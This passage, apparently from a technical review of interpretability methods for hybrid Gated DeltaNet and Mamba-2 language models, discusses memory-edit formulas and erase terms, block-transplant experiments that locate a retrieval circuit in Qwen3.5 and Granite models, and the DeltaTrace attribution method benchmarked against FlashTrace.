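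The third test uses the formula to find the value direction that should raise a target word's logit, then writes it into the memory at one position. In 2,000 such edits, the logit moved in the predicted direction 84.6% of the time. The predicted size was much less useful. Its correlation with the measured size was 0.162, and the pooled R² was −0.06, slightly worse than guessing the average. The median ratio of measured to predicted size was 1.08, so the formula wasn't consistently too high or too low, but it missed by a lot in individual cases.

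Larger edits could still steer the model. Writing the chosen direction at three consecutive positions, at three times the size of the model's own write, made the target word appear in all 300 continuations where the model had initially ranked it between 100th and 1,000th. Without the edit, it appeared in a third of them. Words that the model had initially ranked much lower never appeared. Doubling that edit size made the results worse.

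Steering doesn't require a good prediction of the effect's size, because the erase terms can shrink or reverse an edit's effect but cannot otherwise change its direction, as with ordinary values. A large edit repeated three times can still steer the model after its effect has shrunk considerably.

### The scaling factor absorbs the erase terms

The R² of 0.98 and the correlation of 0.162 come from nearly the same formula at the same head, and they probably differ so much because of G. The R² uses values of G fitted by least squares, with a separate value for each combination of prompt, atom and output token, rather than values computed from the forget gates.

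It makes sense to fit something, because there are many more layers between the head's output and the logits, and their effect on the edit varies from prompt to prompt. But for one prompt and one atom, the full sum over paths is also a single number, so a fitted G can absorb all of it.

In the third row of the table above, the true weight is 0.20, but the weight predicted from the gates is 0.72. A fit would set G to 0.25 instead of 0.9, and the formula would then match the measured change at every edit size, even though it omits a term that removes 72% of the effect. Sharing one G among all output tokens would not reveal the omission, because the erase terms scale the change in every logit by the same factor when the edit is small. The R² does show that the logit change grows in proportion to the edit.

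According to the derivation, G absorbs whatever the erase terms contribute, and the fitted values follow the product of the gates, with a small remainder for each prompt. The second claim would be the relevant evidence, but the derivation gives no number for it.

The 10,000 trials with the correct sign only weakly limit how large the effect of the erase terms could have been. If later tokens had often reversed the edit's weight, some of the logit changes should have had the wrong sign, so the erase terms rarely, if ever, outweighed the direct path at this head. They could still have canceled most of the direct path's contribution, as in the third row, where the sign is also correct.

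### Failures in other models

| Model and head | R² of the formula | Atom closer than deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9, head 4 | 0.98 | 92.4% of 4,851 (three layers) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, layer 12, head 8 | −0.05 | 48% of 600 |
| Mamba-2, 370 million parameters, layer 24 | −0.07 | 88.1% of 2,500 |
| DeltaNet, 1.3 billion parameters, layer 12, head 8 | not reported | 48.3% of 395 |

Ignoring the erase terms cannot be the general explanation for the negative values, because the formula also fails in Mamba-2, which has no erasure. *Low-Bit Recurrent States in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) notes that later tokens in Mamba-2 can only scale an edit by the product of their decays, and *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) also derives this. The formula is therefore exact for the memory itself in Mamba-2.

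The cause must therefore be somewhere else. WriteSAE attributes the failure to a difference in gating, but Mamba-2 has a scalar decay like Gated DeltaNet's. The cause may be in the path from the head to the logits. Normalization could contribute, because it can link an edit in one head to the outputs of others. In the Mamba-2 layers of Nemotron-3-Nano, 12 heads share one normalization, while Gated DeltaNet normalizes each head separately. The atoms might also have the wrong shape, because WriteSAE treats Mamba-2's write as diagonal, though it is an outer product, as in linear attention.

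The same uncertainty applies to the 4B model. It has the same type of layer as the 0.8B model, so strong erase terms could be responsible, but so could the later layers. The atoms also do worse in the 4B model, beating deletion no more often than chance, even though the dictionary reconstructed the memory more accurately than in the 0.8B model.

A fit with a free number for each prompt should rarely do worse than guessing the average, so the negative values may come from a stricter procedure than the one that produced the 0.98. This is unclear from the published description.

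Deleting a write in the DeltaNet head hardly changed the output, so the test had almost no effect to detect. The median divergence from the unedited model was about 0.0002, compared with about 1 at the main Qwen head. The DeltaNet result would otherwise seem more relevant, because that model has erase terms and no forget gates.

That leaves one head with a good fit, out of the 288 in Qwen3.5-0.8B's Gated DeltaNet layers (18 layers with 16 heads each). The replacement test worked about equally well on 15 heads of layer 9, but there is no comparable check of the formula's fit across heads.

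### Full transitions against gates alone

The missing comparison is simple to run. For each edit, one would record the later keys, gates and write strengths, then predict the change in the head's output twice, once from the full product of transitions and once from the gates alone. The full-product prediction must match the measured change up to rounding error, so any gap between the two predictions is due to the erase terms. Later layers can't affect the result. The backward calculation for token weights already gives the full product with little compute.

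The WriteSAE derivation does not include this comparison, but later work on quantization is relevant. Quantization stores the memory with fewer bits, and each rounding error acts as a small edit that later transitions carry forward. Yao and colleagues conclude that an error fades mainly through the gates when later keys rarely share its direction, which is the case the WriteSAE formula assumes. In other directions, the erase terms make the error fade faster.

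*Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) compares measured forgetting with the decay expected from the gates alone in a hybrid model with 27 billion parameters. A one-time disturbance of 1% fell to about 37% of its initial size within 80 to 1,382 tokens, depending on the layer. The longest horizons implied by the gates in those layers were 44,000 to 62,000 tokens. With a horizon of 44,000 tokens, decay alone would leave 97% of the disturbance after 1,382 tokens. This comparison probably overstates the difference, since the longest horizon in a layer may not be typical of its heads. The paper attributes the faster forgetting to later tokens overwriting the memory one key at a time.

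This result is consistent with the fit at head 4. The disturbance there probably covered many key directions, so later keys were likely to overlap with part of it. An atom has a single key direction, and it may go a long time without being erased if the text rarely uses that direction. Still, the result means that ignoring the erase terms is not a safe default for Gated DeltaNet and needs to be justified for each head, direction and distance.

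The gates alone are more useful for comparing heads than for predicting the size of a write's effect. Across 2,304 heads of Qwen3.8-27B, Yao and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.80 between how slowly a head's gates decay its memory and how much rounding error the head accumulates. An analyst could use the gates to pick out heads with long-lived memory, then compute the full product only for those.

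Removing erase-like terms throughout a trained model can also do little damage to its predictions. Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, tested this on TTT-Linear, a related design whose memory also learns by gradient descent as the model processes text. The memory update contains a term that depends on the memory's current prediction, much like the reading that a delta layer subtracts. Hu removed this term from models that were already trained, whereas Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained a separate model without erase terms. Perplexity on about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace* rose by just under 3%, compared with a more than fourfold increase when memory updates were stopped altogether.

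TTT-Linear may erase very little to begin with. Its median effective step size, the closest equivalent of β, was between about 0.001 and 0.04 in every layer, although the layer's normalization makes the two hard to compare. Because of the normalization, the remaining update also still depends on the memory's contents. A novel doesn't specifically test overwriting, and Hu did not check whether the altered models could still replace an old fact with a new one.

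## Retrieval and attribution in larger Qwen3.5 models

A write may survive in one head's memory even if the rest of the model doesn't use it. Two methods from autumn 2026 examine complete hybrid models, including their softmax layers, without listing paths inside a layer. Block transplants show what a group of layers contributes to an answer, and a modified form of backpropagation divides the credit for a response among the input tokens.

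### Which layer retrieves the answer

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) tests retrieval with simple prompts that each contain a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and a question about one key. The model's reply already begins with "The value of mango is" and two asterisks, so the next token should be the value. The paper uses 100 prompts in each of three formats and counts an answer as correct if the right value has the highest logit in the whole vocabulary. Its main model, Qwen3.5-9B, has 32 layers in a repeating pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers (a block) and one softmax layer.

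To locate the retrieval, they cut the model off after each layer in turn and sent its output straight to the unembedding. On a scale from 0 (guessing among the eight values) to 1 (the full model), the score stayed at 0 until they included layer 19, a softmax layer, which raised it to 0.67. They call this layer the reader.

This fits the earlier view that attention layers handle retrieval in hybrid models. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025), disabling nine attention heads of the hybrid Zamba2-7B lowered its MMLU accuracy from 64.3% to 34.9%, even though every recurrent layer was left intact. But the reader computes its query from what the layers below have added to the residual stream.

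### Removing and transplanting blocks

Zeng and colleagues tested each Gated DeltaNet block in two ways. In the removal test, they set the outputs of its three recurrent layers to zero at every position and kept the feed-forward and softmax layers. In the transplant test, they ran two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, and copied the block's output at the final position from the first run into the second. If that output determines what the model looks up, the model should answer the first prompt's question in the second run.

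| Block of Qwen3.5-9B | Accuracy after removal | Reader's attention on the right entry after removal | Answers redirected by transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 1.00 | 0.83 | not applicable |
| Layers 0–2 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Layers 16–18, just before the reader | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

On the other two prompt formats, transplanting layers 16–18 redirected 0.97 and 0.98 of the answers. No other block had any effect.

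When this block is removed, the reader attends little to the right entry, but softmax layers 23 and 27 still recover the answer, so the removal test alone would have made the block look unimportant. The damage shows only in the right value's margin over an alternative, which falls from 23.8 to 11.6 logits. Qwen3.5-0.8B has less redundancy, and removing the corresponding block there cut accuracy to 0.13.

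Layers 16–18 mainly build the reader's query. When Zeng and colleagues computed the query without these layers but kept the normal keys, the right entry received the most attention on only about half of the prompts. When they kept the normal query but computed the keys without these layers, the right entry received the most attention on every prompt. They call layers 16–18 the Address block, layers 0–2 the Encode block, and the whole arrangement an Encode–Address circuit.

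In this retrieval task, a linear map that processes each token separately can replace the Encode block without any loss of accuracy, so the task needs none of the paths between tokens inside the block. Ordinary text needs more than this map, since the same replacement raises perplexity from 10.6 to 44.7.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, also found that the start of the network is critical. In each of several trials, they deleted six random layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B. Perplexity reached 204,370 in a trial where they deleted layer 0 and averaged about 350 in trials where they kept it. However, they also deleted the feed-forward part of each layer, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the recurrence.

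### What the recurrent state carries

The Address block could get the queried key from its input at the final position or from its memory. To find out, Zeng and colleagues ran two prompts up to the second-to-last token, copied the recurrent states of layers 16–18 from one run to the other, and let the model process its own last token. This redirected 0.99 of the answers. Giving the block the other prompt's input at the final position, but leaving its memory alone, redirected none. (If the copied states included the short history that these layers keep for their convolution, part of the effect may come from there.)

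The path sums may be quite short, because the queried key appears in the prepared reply, two or three tokens before the final position. If the block reads it there, each head has only four to eight paths from the key to the output, and few later tokens can erase it.

Listing the paths of one layer would probably not reveal the mechanism. Transplanting the output of any single layer in the block never changed the answer in Qwen3.5-0.8B or Qwen3.5-9B, so the layers must work together. Block transplants also show how the rest of the model uses the result, which a list of paths inside a head can't do. But a transplanted state contains the sum of all its paths, so the experiment doesn't identify the token that wrote the queried key into memory, or show whether later tokens erased or redirected any of what it wrote. The token weight matrices of the three layers would help trace this.

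### Moving blocks between Qwen and Granite

IBM's Granite 4.0-H models have 40 layers. Four are softmax layers, and the rest use Mamba-2, which has no hops between keys. The models still solve the task in the same way, and transplanting their Address outputs between prompts redirects at least 90% of the answers.

Zeng and colleagues then moved whole Address blocks from one family to the other. The families represent text differently, so they recorded matching activations in both models and fitted linear maps between them with ridge regression, a least-squares fit that penalizes large coefficients. These maps connect the moved block to the receiving model. The block processes the receiving model's own sequence, and neither model's weights change.

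| Block from → into | No block | Linear map only | Borrowed block, recurrent layers zeroed | Borrowed block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B → Granite4.0-1B | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Granite4.0-1B → Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B → Granite4.0-7B | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Granite4.0-7B → Qwen3.5-9B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The controls show that the fitted maps and the feed-forward layers cannot build the query by themselves. The transfers into Granite show that a Mamba-2 model can use what a Gated DeltaNet block computes. The transfer from Granite4.0-1B into Qwen3.5-0.8B is more informative about the role of the transitions, because it replaced a block that can erase along a key with one that cannot. Accuracy reached 0.95, so building the query in this task does not depend on non-diagonal transitions.

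The evidence is weaker for the larger pair. The team measured Qwen3.5-9B right after layer 19. The intact model scores 0.75 there, so 0.46 is only a partial recovery. They suspect the cause is that Granite4.0-7B uses two Address blocks with a softmax layer between them, which the transfer left out. The difference in transitions could also contribute.

The task also hardly tests the delta rule, because every key has one value throughout the prompt. The model never has to replace an old value, and the order of the entries doesn't matter. Reassigning some of the keys partway through would test erasure better.

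Some retrieval tasks require the recurrent layers to track a state. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) defines one, parity-conditioned retrieval. With constant-precision numbers, a hybrid of Gated DeltaNet and attention can solve it in a constant number of written reasoning steps. Attention alone needs at least polynomially many steps, and Gated DeltaNet alone has no similar solution. By the parity theorem, the recurrent layers presumably need negative eigenvalues, which Qwen3.5 does not allow. Diagonal layers with negative eigenvalues might also work, so Olmo Hybrid's state-based recall, which involves swaps, is a better candidate for a retrieval task that needs non-diagonal transitions.

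### How the circuit changes with model size

Zeng and colleagues repeated the tests on six Qwen3.5 models. The figures match averages over the three prompt formats.

| Model | Address blocks | Accuracy after removing them | Answers redirected by transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 2B | 1 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 1 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 9B | 1 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 27B | 5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
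| 35B-A3B | 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

In models up to 9B, one block guides three readers, because the first reader influences the later ones. In the two largest models, no single block can redirect the answer, and different blocks guide different readers. The five blocks of the 27B model contain 15 recurrent layers, so to explain the query through paths, an analyst would have to expand many heads and connect them across layers.

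The 27B model answers every question without its Address blocks, but the 35B-A3B model, which activates only 3 billion parameters per token, mostly fails without them, so redundancy does not simply increase with size.

### Dividing a change among the input tokens

Transplants need matched pairs of prompts, but the method in *DeltaTrace* works with any prompt and stored response. It replaces selected prompt tokens with the end-of-sequence token and measures how much the log-probability of the same response changes. It then divides this change among the replaced tokens, so that their contributions add up exactly to the total. A positive contribution means the token supported the response, and a negative one means the token opposed it.

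Ordinary backpropagation uses the slope at one point, which is accurate only for small changes. DeltaTrace uses a secant slope, the change in output divided by the change in input between the masked and original runs. For example, if a is 1 in the masked run and 3 in the original, a² changes by 8. The secant slope is 4, which multiplied by the input change of 2 gives 8. The ordinary slope at 3 is 6, which would predict a change of 12.

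For a product of two numbers, each number's change is multiplied by the other number's average over the masked and original runs. Suppose that a memory entry is 2 and the next token's decay is 0.5 in the masked run, and that they are 10 and 0.9 in the original. The decayed entry then goes from 1 in the masked run to 9 in the original, a change of 8.

| Method | Credit to the entry | Credit to the decay | Total |
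|---|---|---|---|
| Secant rule | 8 × 0.7 = 5.6 | 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 | 8 |
| Ordinary gradient | 8 × 0.9 = 7.2 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 11.2 |
| Decay frozen at 0.9 | 7.2 | 0 | 7.2 |

The last row comes from a list of paths with frozen gates. It leaves out the decay's contribution, although masking changed the decay too.

### Passing credit back through the memory

In a Gated DeltaNet layer, the calculation starts at the last token and works backwards. Let m_t be the slope of the response score with respect to the output o_t, and M_t the slope with respect to the memory S_t. Each memory affects the output at its own position and every later memory, so

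M_t = m_t q_tᵀ + M_{t+1}A_{t+1}ᵀ

where A_{t+1} includes the forget gate. The slope for the value v_t is β_t M_t k_t. If masking changes only the values, unrolling this formula gives each value the same weights as the token weight matrix, so the backward pass sums over all paths. It needs just one step per token, and its running time in a recurrent layer therefore grows linearly with sequence length. The softmax layers still take quadratic time, but the extra memory that DeltaTrace needs grows linearly for both kinds of layer.

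Masking usually changes the keys and gates too, and the same pass assigns credit to those changes. A change in the forget gate gets credit for its effect on how much old memory the layer keeps, and a change in the write strength gets credit for its effect on the size of the correction. The key gets credit twice in each update because it determines both what the layer reads before the correction and where it writes the correction. In the two-token example from the first section, moving the second key lowered the reading at the first key from 9.4 to 7.6. DeltaTrace would credit the whole difference of 1.8 to the second key, because nothing else changed.

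When several quantities change together, DeltaTrace averages two backward calculations for each memory layer, one using the transitions of the original run and one using those of the masked run. For a single product, this gives the secant rule. Over several steps, it can divide the credit unevenly. Suppose a stored value and the next two forget gates are all 1 in the original run and 0 in the masked run, so the output is also 1 in the original run and 0 in the masked run. The value and both gates are equally necessary, but averaging gives the value and the last gate half the credit each, and the first gate none. Real gates rarely change this much, but the example shows that different sets of contributions can add up to the same exact total.

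The backward pass also doesn't show what happens between a write and an output. In the three-token example, it would return the first value's total weight of 0.512, but not the 0.576 that the second token erases or the 0.288 that the third token restores. The second token may get credit for its changed key, but that credit is combined with the credit for everything else the token does and doesn't identify the value it erased. Tokens that keep their original text get no credit, even if their keys erase a masked token's content.

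*Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2023) addresses a similar limitation of ordinary backpropagation, which sums over all paths efficiently but doesn't show whether a few of them dominate. The paper replaces the sum with a maximum, which finds the strongest path with about the same amount of computation. We could do the same for the hops in a DeltaNet head, but the strongest path can be misleading when large contributions cancel, as they do with ten identical keys at β = 2.

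### DeltaTrace against FlashTrace

The comparison method is FlashTrace, from *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It estimates how much each source token contributes to the vectors at the response tokens, then repeats the process for the reasoning tokens that scored highly. It takes the attention weights as given, and its scores are never negative.

Both evaluation measures come from a deletion test. The evaluator masks prompt tokens in 20 steps, starting with those that have the highest attribution scores, and rescores the response after each step on a scale from 1 (intact prompt) to 0 (all eligible tokens masked). RISE is the area under the curve of these response scores. A low RISE means the response score dropped early, so the method ranked the important tokens near the top.

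RISE ignores the sizes of the attribution scores, so Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024) introduced Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS). At each step, MAS takes the gap between the response score and the remaining share of attribution, and adds it to the response score. For example, if the masked tokens held 60% of the attribution and the response score has fallen to 0.1, the gap is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The MAS curve is then at 0.4 instead of 0.1, before a final rescaling. As with RISE, lower is better.

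On Qwen3.5-9B, DeltaTrace had lower RISE than FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks and lower MAS on 12. The table shows five of them.

| Task | RISE, FlashTrace | RISE, DeltaTrace | MAS, FlashTrace | MAS, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 0.378 | 0.264 | 0.484 | 0.337 |
| Questions that combine facts (HotpotQA) | 0.215 | 0.147 | 0.313 | 0.237 |
| Retrieving two values of one key | 0.097 | 0.080 | 0.247 | 0.108 |
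| Retrieving the values of two keys | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.255 | 0.131 |
| Retrieving the values of eight keys | 0.370 | 0.403 | 0.439 | 0.589 |

FlashTrace had lower RISE on all three tasks that ask for several keys, and on the longest chain of variable assignments. But DeltaTrace found more of the text that contained the answers, even on those tasks. With two keys, DeltaTrace's top 10% of tokens included 71.9% of the relevant text, compared with 52.9% for FlashTrace.

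The deletion test probably favours DeltaTrace somewhat, because it masks tokens with the same end-of-sequence token that DeltaTrace uses to define its contributions. Pan and colleagues designed FlashTrace for attention weights, but 24 of Qwen3.5-9B's 32 layers have none, so FlashTrace's results on this model depend on how it is adapted to the recurrent layers.

DeltaTrace did about as well against FlashTrace on Qwen3-8B, a transformer with no recurrent layers, as it did on Qwen3.5, with lower RISE on 10 tasks and lower MAS on 11. So its advantage doesn't seem to come specifically from how it handles Gated DeltaNet. One could test whether crediting the keys and gates improves the attributions by freezing them in the recurrent layers and repeating the deletion test.
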